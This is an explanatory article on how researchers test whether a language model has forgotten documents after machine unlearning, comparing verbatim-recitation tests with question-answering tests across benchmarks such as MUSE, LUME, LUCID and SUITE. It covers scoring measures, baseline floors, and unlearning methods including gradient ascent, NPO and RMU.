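# Testing whether a language model has forgotten a document: reciting its text versus answering questions about it

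## What does it mean for a language model to forget a document?

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, and users can sometimes get it to reproduce pieces of that writing, such as a page of a novel or a stranger's phone number. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen documents from a model after training. Evaluators commonly check the result with two tests, and a model can pass either one while failing the other. In the first, they give the model part of the document and compare what it writes next with the real text. In the second, they ask it questions whose answers are in the document.

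### How a document gets into a model

Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one text is the sum of −log p(token | all earlier tokens) over every token. If the loss were zero, the model would give each token of the text a probability of 1 and could write out the whole text from its opening words.

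A language model learns facts from a document the same way it learns the wording, by being trained to predict the next word. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are". A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, put almost all of its probability for the next word on either "Ron" or "Hermione". The wording of the novels and their plot are both patterns in the same next-word probabilities, and nothing in the training procedure stores them separately.

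Some people want such traces removed to protect privacy. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) lists names, phone numbers, email addresses and private clinical notes among the data attackers had extracted from models. It also describes the chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", and deletion requests under it can cover data that a company has already used for training. The other main reason is copyright. Authors have sued OpenAI and Meta over the use of their books, and *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

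### The retrained model as the standard

The *forget set* contains the documents that a model is supposed to forget, and the *retain set* contains those whose content it is supposed to keep. The *target model* is the model trained on both sets, before any attempt to remove anything. *Unlearning* means changing the target model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. To see how such a model would behave, researchers train a *retrained model* in the same way as the target model but without the forget set.

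The retrained model is the ideal because it was never trained on the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, sets the goal that the unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any measurement and any body of text. Stricter definitions borrow from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. They require that, for every set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ, and that the same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes such guarantees as impractical for large language models. Evaluators therefore compare behaviour on tests.

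The right score on a test of forgetting is not always zero. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that if a model retrained without the forget set gets something right, a correctly unlearned model should get it right too. Unlearning only has to remove what training on the forget set added. They cite a definition of memorization that makes the same comparison for a single training example. It takes the probability that a model gives the correct output when the example was in its training data and subtracts the probability when it was not. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, since no model would call it a chair without having seen that example, while an ordinary, correctly labelled cat scores low.

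In the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the retrained model had never seen the novels, yet it scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about them, against 59.4 for the target model. Many of those points may have come from its retain set, which consisted of fan-wiki articles about the series. An unlearned model that scored 0 on the same questions would have lost more than it had learned from the books. Retain sets differ a great deal between benchmarks (for news, MUSE uses other BBC articles), and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that such choices affect reported results.

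Some researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for making a model match one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give other names to training a model to refuse questions or to suppress a dangerous skill. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from documents outside the forget set. But for removing a particular set of documents, both papers use a model retrained without them as the reference.

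### Why not simply retrain?

Retraining a model for every deletion request is impractical because the company would have to repeat the pretraining computation each time. Meta needed more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to pretrain the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich used. Their unlearning procedure took about one GPU-hour.

A scheme called SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining. Developers split the training data into parts and save copies of the model during training. When they receive a deletion request, they retrain from a copy that was not trained on the document. This guarantees that the document is removed, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scheme can't be applied to a model that has already gone through ordinary training. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds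 that even partial retraining takes too much computation for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

Benchmarks get around this problem by working at a smaller scale. Lee and colleagues began with pretrained models that had not been trained on the documents. For the news articles, they used a version of Llama 2 that Meta had released before the BBC published them, and for the novels, a model whose pretraining data did not contain the books. They made the target model by briefly training one copy further, which is known as fine-tuning, on the forget and retain sets together. They made the retrained model by fine-tuning a second copy on the retain set alone. This makes the comparison practical, but it also means that the target model was trained on the forget set last and in concentrated form. A book that appeared midway through a commercial model's pretraining, along with thousands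 of reviews and summaries, may be harder to remove.

### Methods of unlearning

Most of the methods that researchers evaluate with the two tests adjust the target model's weights. The simplest is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it as ordinary training would. Jang and colleagues applied this to language models in 2022. The method is imprecise because most words in a document have little to do with what is special about it. Eldan and Russinovich gave the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Lowering the probability of "Harry" there mostly makes the model worse at handling the phrase "my name is". The loss also has no upper limit, so the process never stops by itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model's general abilities collapsed quickly under gradient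 ascent and that it began to write gibberish.

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The ordinary training is meant to repair the damage that the ascent causes.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization, or NPO, as a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. They adapted it from a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers; NPO treats the forget set as the worse answers and supplies no better ones. It works like gradient ascent, except that each example's gradient is multiplied by a weight of 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the probability that the model now gives the text, p₀ is the probability that the target model gave it, and β is a setting that researchers choose. The weight starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as p shrinks, so text that the model has already stopped producing no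 longer causes large changes. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

NPO by itself uses only the forget set. Many researchers add one of two retain-set terms. The first is ordinary training on the retain set, as in gradient difference. The second penalizes the model when its predictions on the retain set drift from those of the target model. Lee and colleagues tested NPO alone and with each term, and listed the three as separate methods.

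*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task vectors. To apply them to a document, researchers train the target model further on the forget set until it has thoroughly overfitted. They record how much each weight changed, then subtract that change from the target model's original weights. They hope that moving the weights away from those of the overfitted model will also make the target model forget the document.

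Eldan and Russinovich's "Who's Harry Potter" method replaces the answers they want to remove. For each position in the books, they estimated what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict, partly by swapping distinctive names for generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"). They then fine-tuned the model on those predictions. The fine-tuned model continued the sentence about Harry's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". MUSE uses the same name for a different procedure, which leaves the target model's weights unchanged and adjusts each next-word prediction as the model generates text. The adjustment subtracts a multiple of the extra probability that a copy trained further on the forget set gives to each word.

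Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU as a way to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. RMU fine-tunes the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a large random vector, which later layers cannot easily use. It keeps the activations for text from the retain set near their original values.

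### Two tests on one story

Real books make awkward test material because other documents discuss them. For this reason Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, included short stories that a language model had written around randomly chosen names and places. Their stories run to 150 to 200 words. A shorter one of the same kind might go like this:

> Desmond Fyle repaired accordions in a shop behind the bus station in Tarnow Falls. In March a woman brought him one with a dead key and would not give her name. He opened the bellows and found a bus ticket from 1961 stuck under the reed. The key worked as soon as he pulled the ticket out. He charged her four dollars and kept the ticket in the till.

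For the *regurgitation test*, an evaluator gives the model the first three sentences as a prompt:

> Desmond Fyle repaired accordions in a shop behind the bus station in Tarnow Falls. In March a woman brought him one with a dead key and would not give her name. He opened the bellows and found a bus ticket from 1961 stuck under the reed.

The evaluator then measures how closely the model's continuation matches the last two sentences. A model that never trained on the story might write a sensible ending in which Fyle cleans the reed and hands the instrument back, and it would share a few words with the original by chance. Only a model that has memorized the text is likely to mention the four dollars and the till.

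For the *knowledge test*, the evaluator shows none of the story and asks:

> In which town did Desmond Fyle repair accordions?

The expected answer is "Tarnow Falls". The regurgitation test could not have checked this fact because its prompt reveals the town. MUSE calls what the two tests measure "verbatim memorization" and "knowledge memorization".

A model can pass or fail each of the two tests, so there are four possible outcomes. It fails a test when it does clearly better than the retrained model would, because the extra performance must come from the forget set.

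| | Answers questions about the story | Does not answer them |
|---|---|---|
| **Continues the text** | Fails both tests. The model writes the real ending and names Tarnow Falls. | Fails only the regurgitation test. The model writes the real ending but cannot name the town when asked. |
| **Does not continue it** | Fails only the knowledge test. The model makes up a different ending but names Tarnow Falls. | Passes both tests. The model makes up an ending and cannot name the town. |

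Target models usually start in the top left. For example, the models that Ramakrishna and colleagues fine-tuned for LUME had perfect scores on both tests before unlearning. The retrained model is in the bottom right by definition, but so is a model so badly damaged by unlearning that it can no longer write a sentence or answer any question. To tell the two apart, evaluators also ask questions about the retain set, because a retrained model can still answer those.

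## How is the regurgitation test built and scored?

In the regurgitation test, an evaluator splits each document in the forget set in two and prompts the model with the first part. The model usually continues by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at each step. The evaluator scores each continuation against the second part and averages the scores over all the documents. Scores for the same model can vary widely depending on where the evaluator splits the documents, how much text they use and what they count as a match.

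### Cutting the document

For LUME, Ramakrishna and colleagues pick a random position in the second half of each document and use the sentences before it as the prompt. In the story about Desmond Fyle, the prompt could end after the third or fourth sentence. If it ended after the fourth, the model would only have to produce "He charged her four dollars and kept the ticket in the till."

For MUSE, Lee and colleagues use the first l tokens of each passage as the prompt. They call the resulting score VerbMem:

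VerbMem(f, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ ROUGE( f(x[1…l]), x[l+1…] )

Here f is the model, D is the forget set, |D| is the number of passages in it, and the sum runs over every passage x. f(x[1…l]) is what the model writes when given the first l tokens of x, and x[l+1…] is the rest of the passage. ROUGE is the F1 version of ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

A LUME prompt covers at least half of the document, so it usually introduces the characters and leaves at most about 100 words of a 200-word story for the model to recite. The MUSE design lets an evaluator set the prompt length directly, but it tests only the text that follows the opening of each passage.

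LUME was also the benchmark for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The organizers kept some of the documents private and ran each team's code themselves, because a team with the private retain set could have trained a fresh model on it instead of unlearning. They used the same cut and score, but in their results they subtract forget-set scores from 1 so that higher is better. A regurgitation score of 0.96 therefore means that the model reproduced almost nothing.

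### LUME's documents and models

LUME contains 1,387 documents, with 697 in the forget set and 690 in the retain set. The documents are 393 short stories, 405 biographies of invented people and 589 biographies of real people.

Ramakrishna and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to write the stories. They gave it a random genre for each story, along with the random names and places. The places in the fantasy stories came from a generator of *Dungeons & Dragons* towns. Two of the researchers read every story and removed those that resembled earlier ones. Each invented person has a name, a birthday, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a US Social Security number. The Social Security numbers begin with 900, which real ones cannot, and the home addresses combine a street from one state with a city from another. The real biographies are Wikipedia texts of 100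 to 200 words.

The target models are versions of OLMo, an open model family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both on all three kinds of document until the models could recite them perfectly. They chose OLMo partly because its original training data is public, so anyone can check what it contains. That data includes the Wikipedia biographies but not the stories or invented biographies. If a model continues a story or invented biography with the right names and numbers, it must have learned those details in fine-tuning.

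A regurgitation test is informative only if the target model could recite the text before unlearning. In MUSE, the target models were each fine-tuned for five passes over their text, but the one trained on the Harry Potter books scored 99.8 out of 100 and the one trained on news articles scored only 58.4. The news model has much less recitation to remove, so a 20-point drop is a larger share of its score.

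### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 as a way to grade automatic summaries against human ones. The "L" version uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. If this list has L words, the real continuation has n words and the model's output has m words, then

- recall = L / n
- precision = L / m
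- F1 = 2L / (m + n)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a story continues "Kyle opened the brass door and ran", and a model writes "Kyle opened the iron door and waited". The two texts have seven words each and share five ("Kyle opened the door and"), so F1 is 10/14, or 0.71. If the model instead writes "He bolted through the metal doorway", the only shared word is "the", and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15.

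The first output gets the story wrong, since Kyle waits instead of running and the door is made of the wrong metal. The second is a fair paraphrase. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, whether or not the content is right. This mostly suits a test of recitation, but the score does not measure what the model knows about the story.

*MUSE* reports F1, while the survey *SoK* (2025) notes that unlearning researchers usually report recall without precision. The choice matters when a model keeps writing past the end of the real text. If the "iron door" output ran on for another 13 unrelated words, its recall would still be 0.71 but its F1 would fall to 0.37. Recall suits a copyright or privacy complaint, because the passage has still been copied even if other text follows it. But long, rambling outputs can score higher on recall because they have more chances to include matching words.

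Some researchers turn the score into a yes-or-no result. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to make models copy less, counts a passage as extracted when recall exceeds 0.5. By that rule the "iron door" sentence counts as regurgitation, and so would a 50-word continuation in which 26 of the right words appeared in the right order, whatever came between them.

### Length and position

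A longer prompt usually makes recitation easier. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tried prompts of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens on several books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced more of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, as the prompts got longer, but the gains shrank and it failed to reproduce some passages at any prompt length. A model that passes with a 50-token prompt may fail with a 400-token one. There is no agreed length for the prompt or the continuation. Cooper and colleagues mostly used 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, while Chen and colleagues used 64 and 32 for web pages, and 200 and 50 for books.

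One way to avoid the problem is to measure the smallest share of a text that a model needs as a prompt before it can produce the rest. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) describes a measure based on this share, called extraction strength.

The length of the continuation matters most when an evaluator requires an exact match. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it has a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row and a 0.0027% chance of getting 100. ROUGE-L is less strict, because a model can miss a word and still score on the words after it. But a chance match raises the score more when the continuation is short, as in the paraphrase about Kyle, where the whole 0.15 came from the word "the".

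The position of the cut can matter even more, since models memorize some parts of a book better than others. To account for this, Cooper and colleagues slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and tested the second half of every window. They ran about 27,000 overlapping tests on *The Great Gatsby* alone. They then calculated what share of each book lay inside at least one passage that the model could reproduce with a given probability. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Llama 3.1 70B, this share was 91% at a probability of 1% or more, and 43% at a probability of 50% or more. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, it was below 0.4% at both thresholds.

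They also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta trained it on, but practically all of *1984*. An evaluator who samples a few passages from a large forget set could easily miss a book like that. Cooper and colleagues also generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word, by prompting the model with just the first few words of chapter one.

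### Strict and near matches

Many studies of memorization count a continuation as memorized only if the model reproduces it exactly. Exact matches are easy to check and produce few false alarms, but a single changed comma makes the test miss a copied page. Edit distance is a common way to allow for small differences. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so one extra word near the start can misalign everything after it.

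The two outputs about Kyle show how these measures differ:

| Measure | "Kyle opened the iron door and waited" | "He bolted through the metal doorway" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Correct words before the first error | 3 | 0 |
| Levenshtein distance, in words | 2 | 7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

All of these compare the real text with one output, and greedy decoding produces only one per prompt. That output can understate how much of the text the model remembers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which the correct token was the model's second choice at a single position. The greedy output departed from the real text there and never returned to it, although the model would have written the rest correctly if it had chosen that token.

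The alternative is to calculate the probability of extraction. An evaluator feeds the model the real text, records the probability it gives to each correct token of the continuation, and multiplies these together. This takes one pass through the text and no generation. The negative logarithm of the product is the model's loss on the continuation, although evaluators often restrict the calculation to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which changes the numbers somewhat. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

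The basic calculation covers only exact copies. Extending it to near copies is hard because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) build up many continuations in parallel, keep the 20 most probable at each step, and add up the probabilities of those that end within five edits of the real text. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a near copy, because the search may miss some. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate by random sampling can take 100,000 samples.

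They applied the four possible combinations to OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The table gives the share of passages that counted as extracted:

| | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| **One greedy output** | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| **Probability of at least 0.1%** | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On the same model and passages, the strictest method found less than a quarter of what the most generous one found. The gap grew with model size. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages counted as extracted only when near copies were included, and for 1,289 of those the probability of an exact copy was zero. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing the passage with a single difference, a space after a dash, which an author would probably still consider copying.

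To measure embedding similarity, a separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists, and the evaluator measures how close the two lists are. This could catch the paraphrase about Kyle that ROUGE-L misses. But an invented ending about the same accordion shop might also score fairly high, because it would be about the same things. A language model can also act as the judge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) recommends this after comparing ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 queries and finding poor agreement. The judge in that study checks whether an answer is factually correct, and it accepts paraphrases. This is useful in a knowledge test, but in a regurgitation test it would blur the distinction between copying a text and knowing what is in it.

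Researchers have also tested the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) proposes a check called faithfulness, which tests how well a measure distinguishes models that trained on the forget set from models that did not. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. When *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied this check to 30 models of each kind, ROUGE scored 0.72 and extraction strength scored 0.89. ROUGE-L did better in *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tested a model that handles both images and text. It scored 0.87 and ranked second of 13 measures once robustness was included. How well a measure works seems to depend a good deal on the models and the data, and neither comparison was specifically about continuing documents.

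### Why the floor is not zero

In MUSE, the retrained models had never seen the forget set, yet they scored 20.8 on the news articles (95% confidence interval 18.5 to 23.7) and 14.3 on the Harry Potter books (13.6 to 15.1). Given these intervals, a few unusual passages do not account for the scores.

One reason is that any two passages of English share words such as "the", "of" and "and", and some of them will be in the same order. A competent model can also use clues in the prompt, so after half a paragraph about a politician's new job, it can guess the politician's name and several stock phrases that are likely to come next.

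Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a memorized text a model can predict without having seen it. They continued training a small model twice from the same starting point, once with chosen passages inserted into the data and once without. The second model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first had memorized. Some of the passages were scrambled text, so the proportion may be higher for ordinary prose.

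On stricter measures, models that never trained on a document score much lower. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training cutoff. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Coates's collection. It could reproduce only four small areas of the book, all widely copied quotations that were very likely in its training data from other sources. They included verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

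An evaluator should read a ROUGE-L score against its floor. Training on the forget set raised the score by 85.5 points on the Harry Potter books, but by only 37.6 on the news articles. A model that scores 21 on the news articles has done as well as it should. A score of exactly 0, which some unlearning methods produced, is a warning sign. It means the outputs shared no words with the real text, not even "the", and a model that still writes normal English would almost never produce such outputs over hundreds of passages.

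Ramakrishna and colleagues, who organized the SemEval competition, had no such reference point because they considered it too expensive to train a comparison model from scratch without the sensitive documents. Their scoring treats a ROUGE-L of 0 on the forget set as the best possible result. A model that had never read the stories would probably score above 0, so the competition gave teams a small incentive to suppress the text more than true forgetting would.

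### What a low score can miss

A low score shows that the model did not recite the document from the prompts in the test, but it may still do so from others. Huang and colleagues examined this with GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, after using several methods to make it forget memorized passages. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. The researchers varied the prompts by moving the cut between prompt and continuation up to 20 tokens later, dropping words from the beginning, or replacing a word with a similar one.

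After gradient ascent, the model recited an average of 19 consecutive correct tokens when given the original prompts, 35 with the best of the shifted prompts, and 31 with the best of the reworded ones. For gradient ascent and a related fine-tuning method, the share of passages that the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56% when the prompts were varied. The higher figures come from the most successful of about 1,000 variations per passage, so they describe what a persistent user could extract, not what a typical user would see. A third method, which switches off selected neurons, was more resistant to changes in the prompts, but the model often responded to them with repetitive text.

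The result also depends on the form of the request. Because developers train chat models to answer users, a chat model given half a page of a novel may comment on it instead of continuing it. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B continued about 16% of book passages before ordinary chat training and 1.2% after it, with no unlearning involved. When asked by title for the opening of a well-known book or poem, the chat model gave it 28% of the time, slightly more often than the original model. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that chat training mostly changed when the model recites rather than what it remembers. Repeated sampling can also produce passages that a single greedy output does not.

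Finally, the model may paraphrase the passage. If it ended the accordion story with "The repair cost the woman $4, and Fyle put the old bus ticket in his cash drawer", it would reveal every detail of the real ending. That sentence would score about 0.28 on ROUGE-L against the story's last sentence, not far above the 0.21 that MUSE's retrained model averaged on news articles it had never been trained on.

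## How is the knowledge test built and scored?

The knowledge test for a benchmark can need thousands of questions, so evaluators usually have another language model write them. The tested model's score depends heavily on which questions evaluators ask and how strictly they mark the answers.

### Writing the questions

For LUME, Ramakrishna and colleagues had Mixtral write one question about each story and each Wikipedia biography. They prompted it to find the proper nouns in the text and then write a question with only one possible answer, a word or short phrase. For example, "In which town did Desmond Fyle repair accordions?" would qualify, but "What did Fyle find in the accordion?" would not, because "a bus ticket", "an old ticket" and "a ticket from 1961" are all correct.

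They then gave each question and the full document to three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Titan Text Express and Mixtral itself) and dropped any question that at least one model got wrong.

Each invented person's biography contains the same five personal details, so the researchers filled in templates such as "What is the birth date of John Smith?" and used the stored record as the expected answer. About two thirds of LUME's 3,007 knowledge questions come from these templates. Each story gets only one question, so a model that has forgotten the name of Fyle's town but remembers the bus ticket and the four dollars would pass.

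For MUSE, Lee and colleagues cut the forget set into excerpts of 2,048 tokens. For each question, they gave a random excerpt to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write a question that a reader could answer only from details in the excerpt, along with the shortest possible answer, copied exactly from the text. They discarded any pair whose answer did not appear verbatim in the excerpt. One question is about the share of Israel's arms imports that came from the United States between 2019 and 2023, and its answer is "69%".

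Both filters check that the document is enough to answer the question, but not whether the question could be answered without it. Checking that would require asking a model that was never trained on the document.

### Marking the answers

LUME uses exact match. An answer counts as correct only if it equals the expected one, ignoring capital letters, and the score is the share of correct answers. MUSE uses ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure from its regurgitation test, and calls the result KnowMem:

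KnowMem(f, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ ROUGE( f(q), a )

Here q is a question, a is the expected answer, f(q) is the model's answer, and |D| is the number of question-answer pairs. The sum runs over all the pairs.

One of MUSE's questions asks who will moderate an online event with the politician Ron DeSantis. The expected answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". Two possible answers show how the measures differ:

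| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "David Sacks" | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" | No | 0 | 0.50 |

Exact match rejects a correct answer because it lacks the job description, and ROUGE-L gives a wrong answer half marks for including it.

Exact match works better when the expected answers are very short and the model has learned to give them in that form. LUME's target models had learned to do this, since they started with perfect scores. But unlearning can change how a model phrases its answers. If a model used to answer "Tarnow Falls" and now answers "He repaired accordions in Tarnow Falls", its exact-match score for that question drops from 1 to 0, although it still gives the correct place.

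### Questions a model can answer without the document

On the MUSE questions about news articles, the retrained model scored 33.1 and the target model 63.9, so training on the forget set accounts for about half of the target model's score. The same is true for the Harry Potter books, where the retrained model scored 28.9.

Some of the remaining points come from facts available elsewhere. News articles often repeat old information as background. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, give the example of a question about the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. A model could have learned the answer, 1472, from any encyclopedia. Other articles in the retain set may report the same events. Lee and colleagues had told GPT-4o to avoid questions that common knowledge could answer, but the retrained models' scores suggest that this only partly worked. Partial credit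 probably adds some points too, since ROUGE-L counts a guess of "tech entrepreneur" as half right.

The retrained models' scores are also imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals are 26.8 to 39.5 for the news questions and 22.1 to 35.7 for the books. On the regurgitation test, the intervals are only about 5 points wide for news and 1.5 points wide for books. If an unlearned model scores 38 on the news questions, an evaluator can't easily tell whether it still remembers some of the articles.

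LUME's invented stories mostly avoid the problem of outside knowledge, because a model that has never seen the story has almost no chance of guessing "Tarnow Falls" exactly. LUME's Wikipedia biographies still have the problem, since other pages may mention the same people.

Invented data can be predictable in other ways. Every email address in LUME has the form firstname_lastname@me.com, and the question gives the person's name. A model retrained on the retain set alone would be trained on about 200 of these addresses and could probably infer the forgotten people's addresses. It would then answer about one in five questions about the forgotten people correctly, and a correctly unlearned model should do the same. But Ramakrishna and colleagues treated zero as the ideal in the SemEval competition, and the winning team's 7-billion-parameter model answered only 0.2% of these questions correctly.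 The model had apparently stopped giving even the answers it could have inferred.

### Questions that test wording

Some knowledge questions are closer to short regurgitation tests. Lee and colleagues include this example from the Harry Potter books:

> What does Aunt Petunia tell her son?

The expected answer is "There's more in the frying pan", a line of dialogue from the book. The answer "She offers him a second helping" describes the scene correctly but scores 0 because it shares no words with that line. A model must recite the line to get full marks.

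MUSE's rule that answers must appear verbatim in the excerpt makes such questions more likely. The rule does little harm when the answer is a name or a percentage, because there are few other ways to write it, but it matters more for longer answers. An unlearning method that only disrupts a book's exact wording could lower the score on these questions without removing much knowledge of the plot.

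Knowing someone's Social Security number means being able to produce its nine digits in order, so a question about the number also tests recall of the exact text. If the number comes near the end of a LUME biography, both tests may require the model to produce the same string. Only the prompt differs: the recitation test gives the model most of the biography, and the knowledge test asks a short question. Good results on both tests are then weaker evidence than they look, because the tests measure nearly the same thing.

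Exact matching may work less well for dates. In a sample biography that Ramakrishna and colleagues published, Mixtral received the birth date "1/2/1989" and wrote it as "the first of February in 1989". A model that had learned the date only from this sentence could easily give the correct date in words and fail an exact match with the stored record.

### Asking more questions

The MUSE knowledge test has only 100 questions for 0.8 million tokens of news. Jiang and colleagues built LUCID to see what the test missed. LUCID finds as many facts in a text as it can and writes questions about them.

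LUCID first turns the forget set into a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts School". It does the same for the retain set and removes every fact that appears in both, because the model is supposed to keep those. This left 16,912 of 24,763 facts from the news articles and 27,254 of 41,123 from the books. Another language model then receives each remaining fact with its source passage and writes roughly four questions about it. This produced 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the books.

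Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much of the original graphs the MUSE questions covered. They counted a fact as covered if a question mentioned both of the things it connects, and found 0.78% coverage for the news articles and 7.11% for the books. These estimates are generous, since a question that mentions Harry and Ron counts as covering every fact that connects them. Of the 2,922 covered facts about the books, 84% were also in the retain set, which suggests that many of the MUSE questions about Harry Potter test knowledge that the model should keep.

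They then tested the news models with both sets of questions. The table shows how many answers contained every word of the expected answer in the right order:

| | MUSE questions | LUCID questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model** | 33 | 4,688 |
| **Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift** | 18 | 3,702 |
| **NPO with a penalty for drift** | 19 | 3,780 |
| **Task vectors** | 33 | 4,853 |

The researchers emphasize that LUCID found 142 times as many cases of remembered knowledge in the target model as MUSE. But LUCID used almost 700 times as many questions, and the target model answered a smaller share of them correctly (7%, compared with 33% for MUSE). The change after unlearning is more informative. Gradient ascent removed 45% of the correct answers on the MUSE questions and 21% on the LUCID questions. An evaluator who had only the 100 MUSE questions would think the method worked about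 twice as well.

Jiang and colleagues did not report a retrained model's score on the LUCID questions, so some of the 3,702 correct answers could be lucky guesses or facts the model knew from elsewhere. Such answers would make any unlearning method look less effective. The questions also contain errors. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 76% of the facts extracted from the news articles and 61% of those from the books were accurate. The expected answers matched the source more often, 91% of the time for the news articles and 84% for the books.

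They also marked answers by having a separate model judge whether each one meant the same as the expected answer. This produced much higher counts on the LUCID questions, with 23,605 for the news target model. On the original MUSE questions about the books, the number of answers the judging model accepted rose from 15 to 34 after one version of NPO, although no answer then contained the full expected answer. Unlearning should not more than double what a model knows, so the judging model may have accepted vague or broken answers.

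### Asking in different ways

A model may also fail one question about a fact and answer another. To test this, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, developed SUITE, a benchmark about real events that models already know from pretraining. One of its four topics is the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which a NASA space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch. For each topic, the researchers selected 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each:

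- **Direct:** "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- **Reverse:** "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- **Indirect:** a question that does not name the topic, such as one about how long the flight that ended in disaster in January 1986 had lasted.

Each question has 15 variants, of which ten are paraphrases and five have a blank to fill in. A language model grades the answers. SUITE counts a fact as forgotten only if the tested model doesn't reveal it in any of its answers, so one correct answer out of 45 is enough for the fact to count as not forgotten.

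Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the *Challenger* facts from Llama 3.2 3B using only direct questions. They then measured how many of the facts each kind of question could bring out:

| | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before unlearning** | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| **Gradient difference** | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| **NPO** | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| **RMU** | 4% | 80% | 100% |

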